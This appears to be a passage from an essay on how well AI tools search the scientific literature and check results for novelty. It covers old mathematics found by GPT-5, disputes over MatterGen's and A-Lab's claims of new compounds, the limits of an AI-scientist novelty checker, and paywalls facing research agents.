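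Sawhney and Sellke also put far more effort into each question than most users do. GPT-5 searched for one problem at a time and read papers in detail. Pommerenke's comment is on the seventh page of his paper, so a search of titles and abstracts, like Elicit's, would not have found it.

Old mathematics is also fairly easy to get. A Hungarian institute has collected scans of many of Erdős's papers, and MathSciNet has reviews of papers from long before most journals printed abstracts. Clinical trials in small regional journals and typed theses on local wildlife often have neither a scan nor a review. The 1966 textbook with Rogers's theorem shows that mathematics has gaps too.

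Most important, one paper can settle a mathematical problem. A proof from 1961 is as good as a new one, and an expert can check it without knowing what else has been published. A meta-analysis needs many papers, but one paper can be enough to answer some questions in other fields, such as whether hexamethonium can damage the lungs or whether a chemist has already made a supposedly new compound. For these questions, a model that reads full texts could be very useful even if its recall is mediocre, as long as nobody treats a failed search as proof that no such paper exists.

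## Compounds announced as new that were already on record

In January 2025 Microsoft announced that a laboratory in Shenzhen had made a crystal designed by its AI model MatterGen, which proposes materials with properties that a user asks for. Microsoft's blog post about the work, *MatterGen*, called the crystal, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, "a novel material". In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (2026), the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argues that the oxide is a slight variant of a compound first described in 1971, and that the data Microsoft's team used to check for novelty included a record of that compound.

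If so, better access to the literature would not have helped. The program had the record and failed to recognize it.

### One compound, two records

A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in every direction. The oxides in this dispute have the rutile structure, in which metal atoms sit in rows of fixed positions surrounded by oxygen. The metals in an ordered crystal follow a regular sequence, such as one tantalum atom and then two chromium atoms, while those in a disordered crystal occupy the positions at random.

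Databases record the two versions differently. The record for the ordered crystal has a repeating unit long enough to hold the whole sequence, with a specific metal listed at each position. The record for the disordered crystal has a unit a third as long, with every metal position listed as one third tantalum and two thirds chromium on average. A program that compares the records position by position finds two different structures, even though a chemist may consider them the same material.

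AI models often propose ordered crystals because they are trained largely on quantum calculations, which usually need a definite atom at each position. According to Juelsholt, all the experimental evidence suggests that tantalum and chromium form a disordered crystal.

Microsoft's team tried to deal with this problem. The first version of its paper counted a structure as new if it was missing from the team's reference collection. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee called this definition "certainly not enough". For the final version, *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025), the team wrote a program that can match an ordered structure to a disordered one. It also added 117,652 disordered structures to the 850,384 ordered ones in its collection.

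The share of MatterGen's structures that counted as new then fell from 68% to 61%, so the standard program had missed at least 7 of every 39 repeats. In one search for strong magnets, the number of structures that counted as stable, new and different from each other fell from 248 to 59. Undetected duplicates affect other work in this field too. *All that structure matches does not glitter* found that only about 40% of the structures in a widely used set of carbon crystals were unique.

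The improved program still missed the 1971 compound, probably because that compound has equal numbers of tantalum and chromium atoms, while MatterGen's proposal has two chromium atoms for each tantalum atom. Zeni and colleagues had decided to treat materials with the same elements in different proportions as distinct, though they called this an open question.

Their test of the program could not have revealed the problem. They generated 24,256 ordered versions of 1,196 known disordered alloys, and the program matched every version to its original, but each version presumably had the same proportions as its original. Juelsholt mainly blames disorder and the many possible ways to choose a crystal's repeating unit, but the rule about proportions alone would have made the compound look new.

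### Whether the oxide was new

Tantalum and chromium form rutile oxides in any proportion up to about 65% tantalum, so Juelsholt treats these oxides as a single series. Otherwise, anyone could produce an unlimited number of "new" compounds by changing the proportions slightly.

| Material | Tantalum as a share of the metal atoms | Arrangement of the metals |
|---|---|---|
| Compound described in 1971 | 50% | Disordered |
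| MatterGen's proposal | 33% | Ordered |
| The sample, according to Zeni and colleagues | 33% | Disordered |
| The sample, according to Juelsholt | 43% | Disordered |

The last two rows come from the same X-ray measurements. To estimate a sample's composition, chemists adjust a model of the crystal until its calculated X-ray pattern fits the measured one. Juelsholt noticed that the atoms in Zeni and colleagues' model did not vibrate, which is impossible and distorts the estimated proportions. When he allowed for vibration and corrected for the instrument, the model fitted the data better. He then estimated that chromium oxide, an impurity, made up 10% of the sample's weight, compared with Zeni and colleagues' estimate of 2%.

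Juelsholt concludes that the sample is closer to the known compound than to MatterGen's proposal, but this depends on the fit. He warns that his figure could be wrong because the team did not describe its X-ray instrument. One of his alternative fits, which matched the data less well, put tantalum at 41% of the metal atoms, slightly closer to the proposal than to the known compound.

He accepts that nobody had reported the exact composition MatterGen generated. He would still call a new mixture a discovery if nobody had explored that part of the series, or if its exact proportions gave it especially useful properties, but he thinks this one meets neither condition. The team was aiming for a material with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. The sample reached 169 at most. The known compound, which a chemist could have looked up, is closer to the target at 181.

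*Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), a review of the field, cites a reanalysis that reached the same conclusion about the oxide. Zeni and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, and Juelsholt did not contact them before publishing. Juelsholt also looked through the team's other public proposals and found no more known compounds, apart from some iron oxides that the team had already described as probable versions of disordered ones.

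The *Peer Review File* mentions another old compound. The team had tried to make four of MatterGen's proposals and succeeded with one. A referee pointed out that one of the failures, an oxide of chromium and molybdenum, had the same formula as a compound in a 1978 paper. The chemists in 1978 had needed high pressure to make it, so the referee was not surprised that the team had failed at ordinary pressure. A literature search before the experiment could have warned the team that the compound might need high pressure.

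### The A-Lab dispute and incomplete databases

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an earlier, similar dispute over A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. In 2023 Szymanski and colleagues reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. About two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and other chemists had already reported most of the rest.

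Szymanski and colleagues later corrected their paper. They now count 36 successes out of 57, including some partly disordered compounds, and explain that the targets were new to their prediction platform. That is a reasonable condition for testing whether a robot can work out a recipe it has never seen, but most readers would take "new" to mean that nobody had made the compound before.

Di Gianluca and colleagues then tried to make 34 compounds that large databases predict to be stable or nearly so. Only three were previously unreported and formed in a predicted ordered structure. Ten formed disordered versions of the predicted structures.

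The team had tried to exclude known compounds, mainly by checking the databases. A more thorough literature search afterwards found earlier reports of four of the 34, including a 1974 paper that listed one of the compositions without giving its structure. Two of the four had formed as predicted, so without the later search the team might have reported five successes instead of three.

One of those two was in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main collection of experimentally known structures. But the Materials Project, another large database, had labelled it "theoretical". The Materials Project can also wrongly list a structure as experimentally confirmed. Juelsholt found that it does so for a tantalum-rich oxide with the rutile structure, although the structure distorts at that proportion of tantalum.

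The share of predicted compounds that turn out to be known varies widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues report that Prein and colleagues made 7 of 16 predicted compounds, and that six of the seven were already in the literature. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16, none with a previously reported composition. They had limited themselves to one chemical family of 483 possible compositions and established that 400 were unreported before choosing any. A small, well-mapped family is much easier to check for earlier work than a database of a hundred thousand predictions.

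### When no match counts as novelty

Systems that propose research ideas in words usually check for novelty by searching the literature, and they call an idea new if they find nothing close to it. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, explain how their system for biology does this.

The system splits an idea into four parts: the intervention, its target, the outcome to measure and the organism. A language model suggests synonyms, and the system searches several databases for combinations of intervention and target. It looks for these terms in each paper's title and abstract, and classes the paper as an exact match if it mentions both or irrelevant if it mentions neither. A language model can review the highest-scoring papers, and the system also checks the full text where it has a copy. It then labels the idea as identical to earlier work, narrower, broader,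 a near miss or novel.

Suppose the idea is that hexamethonium damages the lungs. The system should match the 1959 article if it treats "pulmonary" as a synonym for "lung". But it would probably discard the 1953 paper on "hyphex" as irrelevant before a language model processed it, because that record does not mention hexamethonium or the lungs. If the only earlier report of an idea had a record like that, the system would label the idea novel.

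Weidener and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that terms change over time and that different fields use different words for the same thing. For example, a basic science paper may describe a drug's mechanism in biochemical terms, while a trial report describes its effects on patients. Their system also searches by meaning to catch unusual wording. They advise users to treat the novelty check's result as a probability, but its error rate is unknown because they tested only the part of the system that analyses data.

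MatterGen's results give a rough idea of how much that error rate could matter. About 39% of its structures matched something in the reference collection. Suppose the same share of a system's research ideas repeated earlier work. If the check caught half of the repeats, 24% of the ideas it passed as new would still be old, by the formula used earlier for failed Erdős searches. If it caught 90%, the figure would be 6%.

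Weidener and colleagues also say their system uses only open literature, because publishers charge too much for access by software. They estimate it may therefore miss about half the relevant papers. The share of papers that are free to read varies by field, from more than 80% in astronomy to less than 10% in pharmacy and chemical engineering.

A loss of half is probably too high an estimate for the novelty check, because the system mainly compares titles and abstracts, and it searches PubMed and Google Scholar, which also list paywalled papers. Most of the studies that Elicit ranked too low in Lau and Golder's test were open access, although Weidener and colleagues also blame paywalls for its low recall there.

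Paywalls matter more when the earlier finding appears only in the full text. Suppose each paper has a 50% chance of being open, independently of the others. If five papers report the finding, the chance that all of them are closed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If only one does, the chance is 50%. The check is therefore most likely to fail on a result that someone reported once and nobody followed up, as happened with many old studies.

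### Whether to open the literature to research agents

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how two Purdue University researchers gave groups of coding agents a topic or a whole field and told them to make useful progress. The agents picked their problems and methods from papers they had collected. Literature that neither the agents nor the researchers could reach "contributed nothing", Gusev and Bernal Neira write. The agents could not build on results or work on open problems that appeared only there.

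Gusev and Bernal Neira also conclude that when someone calls a result new, it means only that the person did not find it in the literature they could reach at the time. They apply this to their own agents' results, most of which they have not yet checked.

They think it is acceptable for companies to keep research private, but want to end the state "in between", where a paper counts as public knowledge but is behind a paywall or closed to software. They argue that paywalls used to slow research down, but now exclude papers from a growing share of it.

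"Nothing" is probably too strong, because a closed paper's main finding can reach an agent through its abstract, a later review or the model's memory. Gusev and Bernal Neira did not compare runs with and without subscriptions, so they can't say how much their agents missed without them. The Spanish plume study did, and its agents found far more papers after a university login. The argument is strongest for details that appear only in the full text, such as Pommerenke's comment on his five-pointed star.

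Publishers have reasons to resist free access. Subscriptions help pay for editing and organizing peer review, and if reading is free, someone else has to pay, often the author. Weidener and colleagues cite fees of €9,500 to €11,390 per article at journals in the Nature and Cell groups, and report that researchers in high-income countries write about 80% of the articles published with such fees. Author fees pay for new articles, so they do little to make a paper from 1959 free to read.

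Many publishers also don't want AI developers to train models on their text. They have responded by selling access, often through connectors like Wiley's. That could be enough for a novelty check, which only has to find out whether an earlier paper reports the same thing. But the connectors would have to cover most publishers, include the oldest volumes and allow searches for exact terms.

Neither open access nor a connector would have prevented the mistake over the tantalum chromium oxide. Another of Gusev and Bernal Neira's proposals might have helped. They want researchers to publish each result with a record of what their search for earlier work covered. If the announcement of the oxide had listed the known compounds of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, with the reason the program had rejected each one, a chemist could have spotted the 1971 compound in minutes.
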